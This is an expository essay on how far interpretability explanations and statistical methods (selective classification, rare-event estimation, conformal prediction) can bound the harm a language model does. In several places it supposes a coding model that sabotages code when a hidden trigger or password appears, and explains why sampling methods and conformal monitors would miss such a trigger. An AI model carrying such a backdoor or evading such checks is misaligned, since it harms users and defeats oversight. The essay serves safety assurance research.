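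The worst prompts often involve romantic objects. The dataset's eight objects appear equally often, so we would expect "kiss" and "necklace" together to account for two or three of the ten worst cases. They account for six with free pairing and seven with the original pairing. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones, but they did not identify them.

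Patterns in a short list of failures can also be misleading. In all ten worst cases with free pairing, someone with a man's name gives something to someone with a woman's name, and the corrupted prompt has only men's names. With the original pairing, seven of the ten recipients have men's names, so the pattern seems to depend on how the researchers paired the prompts. Both lists include the romantic objects and a few basketballs.

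The results for the other two circuits were mixed. With free pairing, seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter named "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not mention it. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not statistically confirm any pattern in which inputs fared worst, and some failures looked random to them. The greater-than circuit had no serious failures. Its most likely answer matched the network's in all ten of the worst cases with free pairing. Its worst inputs were years such as 1694, which is predictable from the task because few two-digit endings are possible after such years.

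*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) suggests why a single circuit might fail on some IOI prompts. It traced a separate circuit for each prompt in three language models and found that no one circuit handles the task. The circuits change systematically with the structure of the prompt and form clusters, so an explanation based on one cluster could fail on prompts from another. This paper also traced only prompts that the model answered correctly.

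### How many samples a worst-case test needs

A researcher who tests a circuit on a sample can miss its worst failures. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many samples are enough to put an upper limit on a high percentile of the divergence. Suppose we want a number that at least 99% of all pairs stay below. We could use the sample's own 99th percentile, but it will often be slightly too low. They therefore add a safety margin and use, for example, the sample's 99.5th percentile. The binomial distribution gives the probability that this value is at or above the true 99th percentile. Some of their results are:

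| Percentile to limit | Safety margin (percentage points) | Confidence | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 1 | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.5 | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.5 | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 | 99.9% | 31,236 |

In the first row, with 59 samples and a margin of 4 points, the researcher uses the largest divergence in the sample. That value is below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 samples are, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

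The million pairs in the main experiment are not independent, because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of half a point. A limit on the 99th percentile does not show how bad the worst 1% of pairs can be. It also applies only to prompts from the same source as the sample, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso note that the circuit might do very badly with objects outside the list of eight.

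### People outside the interpretable part of a model

Some hybrid classifiers use simple rules on some inputs and a black box on the rest, and the inputs left unexplained can be people. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) studied who these people are. The models predicted reoffending within two years in a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants in Florida, income above $50,000 a year in a dataset of 48,842 people from a US census, and employment in a dataset of 208,358 people from a later American survey.

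Coverage is the share of a demographic group's members whom the rules handle. The disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest coverage among the groups. If the rules handle 80% of men and 50% of women, the disparity is 0.3.

The researchers trained 10,010 models with each of four methods, using ten settings and 1,001 runs per setting. After removing duplicates, they sorted the models by overall coverage and kept those that were about as accurate as the reference for their coverage level. They found substantial disparities in coverage by age, gender and race in nearly every experiment. In several cases the disparity was close to 1.0, meaning the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost no one in another. One method generally gave African-American defendants lower coverage than the other racial groups.

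The disparities were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of the people. In 29 of the 36 combinations of method, dataset and attribute, the disparity rose significantly and then fell as coverage increased. This is partly arithmetic. If two groups are equally large, the disparity can be as high as 1.0 at 50% overall coverage, but it is at most 0.1 at 95%, because neither group's coverage can then be below 90%.

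This limit does not protect small groups, because an explanation with 95% coverage can leave out every member of a group that makes up 5% of the inputs.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues also asked whether a given person is left out for any good reason. They looked at all the models of similar accuracy and calculated f, the share of them in which the rules handle that person. Their measure of arbitrariness is

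arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |f − 1/2|

Arbitrariness is 0 for a person if the models all treat them the same way, 1 if the rules handle them in exactly half of the models, and 0.2 if the rules handle them in nine models out of ten. It was generally low when the rules handled nearly everyone or nearly no one, and much higher in between. For many people, then, receiving an explained decision depended on which of several equally good models training happened to produce.

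They then modified two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a disparity between groups above 0.05 on the training data. This greatly reduced the disparity on new data from the Florida dataset and hardly changed accuracy. Results on the other two datasets were similar. The treatment of individuals, however, remained about as arbitrary as before. Developers often have some choice about which inputs to leave unexplained, and a different choice can have little effect on accuracy.

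Many explanations may also fit a neural network about equally well, and each could leave out different inputs. But Jabbar Zare and colleagues studied only rule-based classifiers for tables of data, so we can't tell from their figures how large this effect would be for a language model.

### How much of a large model's behaviour researchers can explain

For larger language models, researchers usually study one prompt at a time. Anthropic's main tool is the attribution graph, which traces how a model gets from a prompt to its next word. To build the graph, researchers first train a more interpretable substitute for part of the model, made up of features like those in a sparse autoencoder. The graph shows which features influenced which others. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which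 help to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This appears to be the latest published estimate. Anthropic has written about the method several times since, including in May 2026, without updating the figure.

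Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying themselves, so the figure doesn't measure coverage. They also said that the share was hard to quantify, and that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so a prompt in the successful quarter can still have a large unexplained part. It isn't always clear whether a failure comes from the method or the model. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other poems, the method may have missed the plan, or the model may not have made one.

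At least some of the failures had a common cause. A language model's attention layers carry information from earlier words to later ones, and the original graphs did not explain why the model attended to particular earlier words. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, say that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, because where the model attended was the main thing to explain. For example, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model's answer of "B" came from the "B" in the list of options, but not why the model had picked that option.

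Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to show which features make the model attend to a particular word. In the multiple-choice example, they found that the model attends to an option when a "correct answer" feature is active on it. They could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because part of the computation was in the reconstruction error. They do not say how many more prompts the new method explains.

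Researchers can also think they have explained a prompt when they have not. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that seemed to stand for "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered when the model had to give the numerical code for green. A researcher who relied on the usual descriptions of these features could have included the wrong one in the explanation.

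Automation may help researchers examine many more prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) produced graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, using the small model Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers looked at ten of them and found two worth presenting. In one, the model seemed to be planning to name a river before the text had mentioned water. Because the researchers were looking for interesting examples, two in 1,000 is not a success rate and cannot be compared with Anthropic's figure of a quarter.

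## From the share explained to a bound on harm

A developer who knows an explanation's coverage still has to work out how much harm the network could do. Research on selective classification is a starting point, because it relates the share of inputs a classifier answers to the mistakes it makes on those inputs.

### The coverage-risk curve

The oldest approach is Chow's rule, which, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains, assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed amount r to an abstention. If the classifier's best guess has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when 1 − p is no more than r. With r = 0.1, it answers when its guess has at least a 90% chance of being right. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that under the best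 possible rule, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone.

El-Yaniv and Wiener leave out the penalty for rejecting an input and ask which combinations of coverage and error a classifier can achieve. They define risk as the average loss on the inputs that the selection function accepts. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, this risk is the selective error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a classifier's whole performance with a risk-coverage curve, which gives the risk at each level of coverage.

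To draw the curve, a researcher needs a confidence score for each input and a threshold below which the classifier abstains. The classifier from earlier got 60 of 1,000 scans wrong, and 45 of those errors were among the 100 scans on which it was least confident. If it answers everything, coverage is 100% and the selective error is 6%. Raising the threshold to exclude those 100 scans gives a second point, at 90% coverage and 1.7% error. If the 100 next least confident scans contain 10 of the remaining 15 errors, excluding them too gives a third point, at 80% coverage and 0.6% error.

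A curve that falls quickly as coverage drops shows that the score is good at picking out likely mistakes. If the curve stays flat, rejecting inputs by score is no better than rejecting them at random. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with the best possible one, in which the classifier rejects all its wrong answers before any right ones. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the best possible selective error is zero up to a coverage of a, and 1 − a/c at higher coverage c. The scan classifier could therefore have made no errors at 94% coverage, so its error at 90% is 1.7 percentage points above the ideal.

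Part of this gap comes from inputs that are ambiguous for any classifier, and part from scores that put inputs in the wrong order. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual ways of correcting overconfidence do little about the second problem. These methods rescale the scores but mostly leave the order unchanged, so the classifier still accepts largely the same inputs at each level of coverage.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A designer can set a maximum selective error and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error. The greedy algorithm of Pîslar and colleagues takes the first approach, but with a minimum faithfulness instead of a maximum error. Its results at different thresholds are therefore points on a similar curve for explanations.

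None of these points reflects what happens on the rejected inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input, and they recommend selective classification for uses where partial coverage is acceptable. Explanations of two coding models could have identical curves even if, on the unexplained 5% of prompts, one model is harmless and the other always writes sabotaged code.

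Chow's rule counts each rejected input as a loss of r. The designer can set r because they know what will happen to a rejected input, such as a review by a radiologist. Nobody can set the loss for an explanation's abstention this way, because it depends on how often the network does harm on the unexplained inputs. The developer has to measure that rate or bound it.

### A bound on total harm

Let c be the coverage, h_E the harm rate on explained inputs and h_U the harm rate on unexplained inputs. The total harm rate is then

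H = c·h_E + (1 − c)·h_U

This is the law of total probability applied to explained and unexplained inputs. It holds for any explanation and any definition of harm, as long as all three quantities refer to the same distribution of inputs. In the earlier example, a network was dangerous on 20 of 10,000 inputs, and all 20 were among the 500 that its explanation did not cover. So h_E is zero, h_U is 4%, and H is 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%.

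If nobody knows anything about the unexplained inputs, h_U could be as high as 1. Even if the network is safe on every explained input, we can then conclude only that H is at most 1 − c. With 99% coverage, that limit is 1%, which would allow up to 10,000 harmful outputs a day for a model that receives a million requests a day. To show a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000 from coverage alone, a developer would have to explain at least 99.99% of inputs and show that the network is harmless on all of them.

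This limit assumes the worst about the unexplained inputs. Developers can usually improve on it without explaining anything more, by running the network on those inputs and checking what it does.

### How many harmless trials are enough

Suppose a developer has a harm budget of 1 in 10,000 and wants to show with 95% confidence that the network stays within it. In each trial, they draw an input at random from the distribution the network will face in use, run the network and judge the output. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The developer needs enough trials that a network at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

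n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is about 3 ÷ p when p is small

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 trials, or about 30,000, all of them harmless.

Now suppose the developer has an explanation with 95% coverage that shows the network to be harmless on every explained input. The other 5% can then use the whole budget. Since 0.05 × h_U must be at most 1 in 10,000, h_U can be as high as 1 in 500, and about 1,500 harmless trials on unexplained inputs are enough to show this. If the explanation shows only that h_E is at most 1 in 20,000, the explained inputs could use up almost half of the budget, and the developer needs about 2,850 trials. The requirement rises steeply as the limit on h_E gets closer to the budget:

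| Limit on h_E from the explanation | Highest h_U within the budget | Harmless trials needed on unexplained inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 500 | 1,497 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 952 | 2,852 |
| 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 2,083 | 6,240 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

In the last row, the explanation saves no testing. If the limit on h_E is above about 1 in 9,500, the explained inputs alone could exceed the budget, and no amount of testing on the unexplained inputs would help.

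The reduction in trials depends entirely on the explanation. Confirming by testing that h_E is at most 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 harmless trials on explained inputs, twice as many as testing the whole system without an explanation. The 95% confidence also applies only to the trials on unexplained inputs. If the developer is only 95% sure that the explanation is right about h_E, the total doubt can reach 10%. To keep it at 5%, they could require 97.5% confidence in both the explanation and the trials, which would raise the number of trials in the first row to about 1,840.

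The developer also saves less work than it may appear from the table, because only about one prompt in 20 is unexplained. To find 1,500 unexplained prompts, they would have to collect and sort about 30,000. This is worthwhile if sorting a prompt takes much less work than judging an output, as it may when an expert has to read long programs for signs of sabotage. The sorting must also be accurate, because if the developer mistakes an unexplained prompt for an explained one, they won't test it, and the calculation will treat it as though the explanation had shown it to be safe.

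*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists the conditions that make this kind of testing valid. The tests must be drawn at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, the test environment must reproduce the real one, each result must be judged correctly, and the future must resemble the past. Each condition is hard to satisfy for the coding model. If reviewers recognise only half of the sabotaged programs, the developer needs twice as many harmless trials. If the share of unexplained prompts grows from 5% to 20% after release, an h_U of 1 in 500 gives a total harm rate of 4 in 10,000, four times the budget. An attacker who chooses the prompts can raise that share deliberately.

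The formula also assumes that the developer fixes the number of trials in advance and that none of them shows harm. To allow for one harmful result, the developer has to plan for about 2,370 trials instead of 1,500 in the first row of the table. Stopping early or adding trials after looking at the results requires other methods, such as confidence sequences.

Engineers already rely on understanding to reduce testing. Aircraft makers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also examine the design closely enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that the design has no faults, then n hours of testing without a failure makes another 10n hours without a failure likely.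 Without that prior confidence, the chance of even another n hours without a failure is only about 50%.

An explanation of a neural network could in principle supply the same kind of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is not currently feasible to understand machine learning systems well enough for this, and recommend surrounding them with simpler components that check their behaviour. Their aircraft example also assumes near-complete understanding of the whole system. An explanation with 95% coverage does not provide that, so the developer has to test the unexplained inputs separately.

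### From "explained" to "safe"

The worked example assumed a limit on h_E, but IIA, the usual measure of an explanation, does not provide one. IIA measures how often the network and the explanation agree on a task's output after a swap. Harm may involve a different part of the output. Suppose an explanation describes how a coding model decides which library function to call. Researchers swap internal values between prompts and check whether the model calls the function that the explanation predicts. The model could pass every test and still insert a security flaw three lines later, because the tests do not check those lines.

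A faithful explanation can also describe dangerous behaviour. If a model sabotages code whenever a certain company's name appears in the input, an explanation that includes this rule could have perfect IIA. The inputs with that name would count as explained, and the network would be harmful on all of them. The explanation would help a developer try to remove the behaviour, but until they succeeded, it would raise the estimate of h_E.

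We can separate these problems by writing

h_E ≤ a + d

Here a is the share of explained inputs on which the predicted behaviour would be harmful, and d is the share on which the network does something other than what the explanation predicts. Any harm on an explained input falls into at least one of these groups. The bound only works if the explanation predicts every aspect of the output that matters for harm. If it predicts only one line of a program, for example, a flaw in another line would not count toward d.

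Even for an explanation like that, IIA does not measure d, because swaps put the network into artificial states and d concerns what it does when nobody interferes with it. Even if we assume that an input fails its swaps whenever the network departs from the explanation on it, the 98% threshold that Li and colleagues use allows about ten inputs in 1,000 to fail every swap. If the network also departed from the explanation on those inputs, d would be 1%, or 200 times the limit of 1 in 20,000. Many of these departures could be harmless, but the developer would need separate evidence for that.

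A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because researchers can check only a sample of inputs. To show with 95% confidence that d is below 1 in 20,000, they would need about 60,000 independent inputs with no departures, as many as they would need to test h_E directly. An explanation therefore reduces testing only if researchers have reasons to believe that it holds on inputs they have not checked. For the addition network, they can avoid the problem by checking all 1,000 inputs. For a language model, they would need an argument from the model's weights or structure that the mechanism they found controls the output throughout the explained region and that nothing else can override it.

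### Weighting coverage by severity

So far every harmful output has counted the same, but a deleted database is worse than an insulting reply. Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. Selective classification can also account for severity. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines selective risk as the expected loss from mistakes on accepted inputs, so a missed cancer can count for more than an unnecessary follow-up test.

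We can apply the same idea to coverage by giving each input a weight for the worst harm that the network could do on it:

severity-weighted coverage = (total weight of explained inputs) ÷ (total weight of all inputs)

Suppose an AI assistant receives 10,000 requests. An explanation covers 9,500 of them, all ordinary questions with a severity weight of 1 each. In the other 500, the assistant has permission to change a company's servers, and each of these requests has a weight of 100. Unweighted coverage is 95%, but severity-weighted coverage is 9,500 ÷ 59,500, or about 16%.

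If the budget of 1 in 10,000 now applies to harm multiplied by its weight, and the explained requests are harmless, then 0.05 × 100 × h_U must be at most 1 in 10,000. The harm rate on the server requests can then be no higher than 1 in 50,000, so the developer needs about 150,000 harmless trials instead of 1,500.

The weights have to reflect what the network could do, given its tools and permissions, because nobody yet knows what it will do on unexplained inputs. They are also judgements, so a developer could choose them to make coverage look high. A safer approach may be to set a separate harm budget for each level of severity, which avoids having to weigh minor harms, such as insults, against severe ones, such as a deleted database. The most severe category will often need a budget so small that ordinary testing cannot show the network meets it.

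### Harm too rare to sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 harmful outputs for every billion queries. If 95% of inputs are explained and those inputs are harmless, limiting harm to one output per billion queries would require a developer to show that h_U, the harm rate on unexplained inputs, is at most 1 in 50 million. That would take about 150 million trials on unexplained inputs with no harmful outputs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of events that may never appear in an ordinary sample.

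In importance sampling, the researcher draws inputs from a distribution in which the harmful behaviour is more common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one prompt per million, and a researcher puts it into half of the test prompts. The phrase is now 500,000 times as common as in real use, so each harmful output it causes is given a weight of 1/500,000. If 100 of 1,000 test prompts lead to harm, all because of the phrase, the estimated harm rate is 0.1 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 5 million.

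*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this approach on language models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular next token on eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as strings of random English words. They found the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model on more than four billion prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The importance sampling methods used the model's gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output, to find prompts that made the target token more likely.

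Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probabilities without finding any such prompts. They recorded the model's final activations on ordinary prompts and split each into two uncorrelated parts. They combined every first part with every second part, so that 65,000 activations could give about four billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target token. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to how far the target token was from being chosen, was hardly better than always guessing the same number.

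These conditions were easy in some respects. Wu and Hilton drew each token of a prompt independently, whereas tokens in real text depend on one another, and a developer could filter out a single bad token. They say the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or actions in the world. They suggest studying such behaviours by having another model judge whether the output is harmful, for example by checking a program for bugs.

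An estimate of zero is particularly dangerous for a safety argument. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and therefore returns zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula they fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not do this, because the true probability is what they are trying to estimate.

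Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive events, each with a probability of one in ten. The researcher starts with some samples, keeps the tenth that come closest to the behaviour, makes small random changes to produce new samples at least as close, and repeats. Parulekar and Liu apply this to a model's activations instead of its prompts. The changed activations have to resemble ones that real prompts would produce, so the method relies on a statistical model of ordinary activations, and its estimates can be wrong if that model is wrong.

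They tested the method on small models, for probabilities in the same range as before. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's recombination method for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the use, and that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks.

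Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same step-by-step idea to models whose internals they cannot see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate each prompt from a list of random numbers, which lets them change the prompt slightly and defines its probability. If they keep the most extreme tenth of the samples in each of three rounds, and 15 of 100 samples then pass the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15, or 1.5 in 10,000. Some estimates took as few as 200 model runs.

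The two behaviours in their study were extremely long answers and extreme repetition. Both come in degrees, so researchers can tell which samples are getting closer to the behaviour. The prompts come from a mathematical construction, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not show how common a behaviour would be in real use. The probabilities are useful for comparing models, but a developer could not use them as h_U in the formula for total harm.

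Harm can also be rare because a model answers the same prompt in different ways and few of those answers are harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely the harmful answers are. The researchers alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version, collect its answers to a prompt, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing even one harmful answer that rare. The method could still miss harm if the original model misbehaves in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

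Jones and colleagues use this variation between answers to predict what will happen with more prompts. They call the probability that a prompt produces a harmful output its elicitation probability. Even if 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of only 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce a harmful output. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

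Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows in a regular pattern as the number of prompts increases. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Each time n increases tenfold, −ln(p) is multiplied by roughly the same factor. For example, if p is about 1 in 22,000 for n = 100 and about 1 in 3,000 for n = 1,000, then −ln(p) falls from 10 to 8, a factor of 0.8. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 5.12, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 170. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set and base it on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

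The paper's main test took 100 to 1,000 prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances, and used them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some much larger errors brought the average error to a factor of about 50. If h_U were 50 times higher than a developer's estimate of 1 in 500, the total harm rate in the worked example would be 50 times the budget. A forecast like this can warn a developer about a problem, but it does not give the 95% confidence that the trials do.

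The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. To estimate h_U with any of these methods, researchers would have to apply it only to unexplained inputs and would need a large enough sample of those inputs or a precise description of their distribution.

A hidden trigger could defeat most of these methods. If a model sabotages code only when a prompt contains an exact password, a prompt with most of the password produces no more sabotage than one with none of it. The step-by-step methods then have no partial progress to follow, importance sampling is unlikely to find the password, and the elicitation probabilities in the test set don't reveal that one prompt in a billion will behave differently. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that gives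 a particular hash, but anyone who knows what the model computes can treat its outputs as random and easily estimate the probability of that hash. They therefore still want researchers to develop methods that use a model's internal activations, even though importance sampling did better in their experiments.

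## What conformal and other statistical guarantees promise

Some statistical methods have guarantees that hold however inaccurate the underlying model is. A developer could use them to limit how often an explanation fails, or how often a monitor raises a false alarm, without knowing how the network works. But each guarantee applies only to certain inputs and under certain assumptions. A safety argument fails if the developer applies a guarantee about explained inputs to unexplained ones.

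Many of these methods belong to conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one. Most of the paper's examples concern predictions, such as the label of an image, but the theorems also apply to explanations if the assumptions hold.

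### Testing whether a new input resembles the explained ones

Suppose a developer wants to check each new prompt to a coding model and flag the ones that look unlike the explained prompts. They need a score that is higher for stranger prompts, such as the distance between the model's activations on the prompt and its usual activations. They also need a calibration set, which is a sample of explained prompts that they did not use to find the explanation or to design the score. The conformal p-value of a new prompt is then

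p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration prompts. If there are 999 of them and 20 score at least as high as the new prompt, p is 21/1,000, or 0.021.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration prompts and the new prompt would not change their joint probability. This holds if all the prompts are drawn independently from the same source. If the new prompt is also an explained one, its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. So p is equally likely to be 1/1,000, 2/1,000 or any other step up to 1, and has a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less. A developer who flags every prompt with a p-value of at most 0.05 will therefore flag 5% of explained prompts on average. Ties between scores can make this share smaller but not larger.

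The lowest possible p-value depends on the size of the calibration set. With 999 calibration prompts, no prompt can get a p-value below 1/1,000, because the formula counts the new prompt itself. If the developer wants at most one false alarm per 10,000 explained prompts and sets the threshold at 0.0001, the test will never flag anything. They would need at least 9,999 calibration prompts.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer will use only one, and the resulting false alarm rate could be somewhat higher or lower. We can calculate from a formula in Angelopoulos and Bates that, with 999 calibration prompts, the rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

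This test limits false alarms on explained prompts, but it does not limit how many dangerous prompts it accepts. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a filter for toxic online comments. They calibrated it on harmless comments so that it would flag at most 10% of them, and it caught 70% of the toxic ones. The theorem guarantees the 10% limit on false alarms, but the share of toxic comments caught depends on how well the score separates them from harmless ones. If the score were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, and the filter would catch only 10% of toxic comments.

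The result could be even worse for a model with a hidden trigger, such as one that sabotages code whenever a certain company's name appears. A prompt with that name may look ordinary in every other way. If the name doesn't affect the score, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will accept about 95% of the triggered prompts. A high p-value therefore shows only that the prompt is not unusual by this particular score, and an explanation may still fail to cover it.

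A developer could instead calibrate on dangerous prompts. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a similar method for medical scans that calibrates separately on scans with and without cancer, so that each class gets its own guarantee. With 19 or more dangerous prompts, the developer could set a threshold that accepts at most 5% of future ones. But those prompts would have to come from the same source as the future ones, and a developer worried about undiscovered behaviour has no such sample.

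The same reasoning about ranks can determine when a language model should refuse to answer. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) sets a threshold on a risk score so that the model refuses at most a chosen share of prompts. This protects users from too many refusals but does not limit the harm in the answers the model still gives.

### Limiting the error on explained inputs

The developer may care more about selective error, the rate at which the explanation and the network disagree on explained inputs. Suppose they score how well each input fits the explanation and count an input as explained if its score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold usually lowers the selective error, but not always, because the few inputs that still pass may include most of the disagreements. Basic conformal methods require the error to move in only one direction as the threshold changes.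 Angelopoulos and Bates therefore use Learn then Test, which has no such requirement.

The calculation is simple if the developer fixes the threshold in advance. Suppose they draw new inputs at random until 500 have passed it, and the explanation and the network disagree on 2 of them. The observed rate is 0.4%, but the true rate could be higher. Its 95% upper bound is about 1.3%, the rate at which the binomial distribution gives a 5% chance of 2 or fewer disagreements. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is at most 1%, the developer would need 628 accepted inputs with 2 disagreements, or 299 with none.

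It is harder if they choose the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose they try 20 thresholds, and the true error is slightly too high at all of them. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

For each threshold, Learn then Test tests the hypothesis that the error is too high, and keeps only the thresholds for which it can reject this hypothesis. It corrects for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the 20 thresholds, which leaves 0.25% for each. The upper bound for 2 disagreements in 500 then rises from 1.3% to 2.0%.

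A less costly option is to decide the order of the tests before looking at the data, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest. The developer can then use the full 5% for every test but has to stop at the first failure. With a limit of 1%, the results might look like this:

| Inputs accepted | Disagreements | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 480 | 1 | 0.98% |
| 650 | 2 | 0.97% |
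| 800 | 5 | 1.31% |

The developer can use the third threshold. They cannot try looser ones after the fourth has failed, even if one would have passed.

The trials also have to be independent, and swaps that share inputs are not independent. If each trial is a swap, the researcher should draw two new inputs for it, so 500 swaps use 1,000 inputs.

The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the average selective error on accepted inputs from the same distribution is below the limit. It doesn't apply to the inputs that the threshold excludes. It can also be much too weak for a safety argument. In the earlier harm-budget example, the developer wanted to show that the network departs from its explanation on at most 1 in 20,000 explained inputs, and a bound of 1.3% is more than 200 times that rate.

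### Guarantees that abstaining can satisfy

Some guarantees allow a system to either answer correctly or give no answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that asks a language model the same question several times (e.g. ten) and ranks its answers by frequency. The method uses a set of questions with known answers to determine how many of the top answers to return for a new question. It can also warn that the right answer may not be among those the model gave.

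With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the result either includes an acceptable answer or, if the model never produced one, is flagged. Mouzouni proves that this holds for any system. Even a system that never gives an acceptable answer satisfies the guarantee, because the flag counts as a success.

The flag can also appear on easy questions. Suppose calibration requires the method to return the top two entries in the ranking. If the model gives the same answer all ten times, there is no second answer, so the flag takes its place. Mouzouni acknowledges that the guarantee is then weak for individual questions. The paper also estimates how often the most frequent answer is acceptable by itself, a rate that abstaining cannot improve. The estimates range from 66.5% to 96.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

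A trivial model that is silent on every input would satisfy a guarantee for explanations such as "correct or silent on at least 99% of inputs". Such a guarantee is therefore informative only if the developer also reports the explanation's coverage.

An explanation also has to leave out a minimum share of inputs to reach a given selective error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, June 2026) gives a lower bound on abstention for language models on tasks such as finding names in text. The argument works for any measure of error, including disagreement between an explanation and a network.

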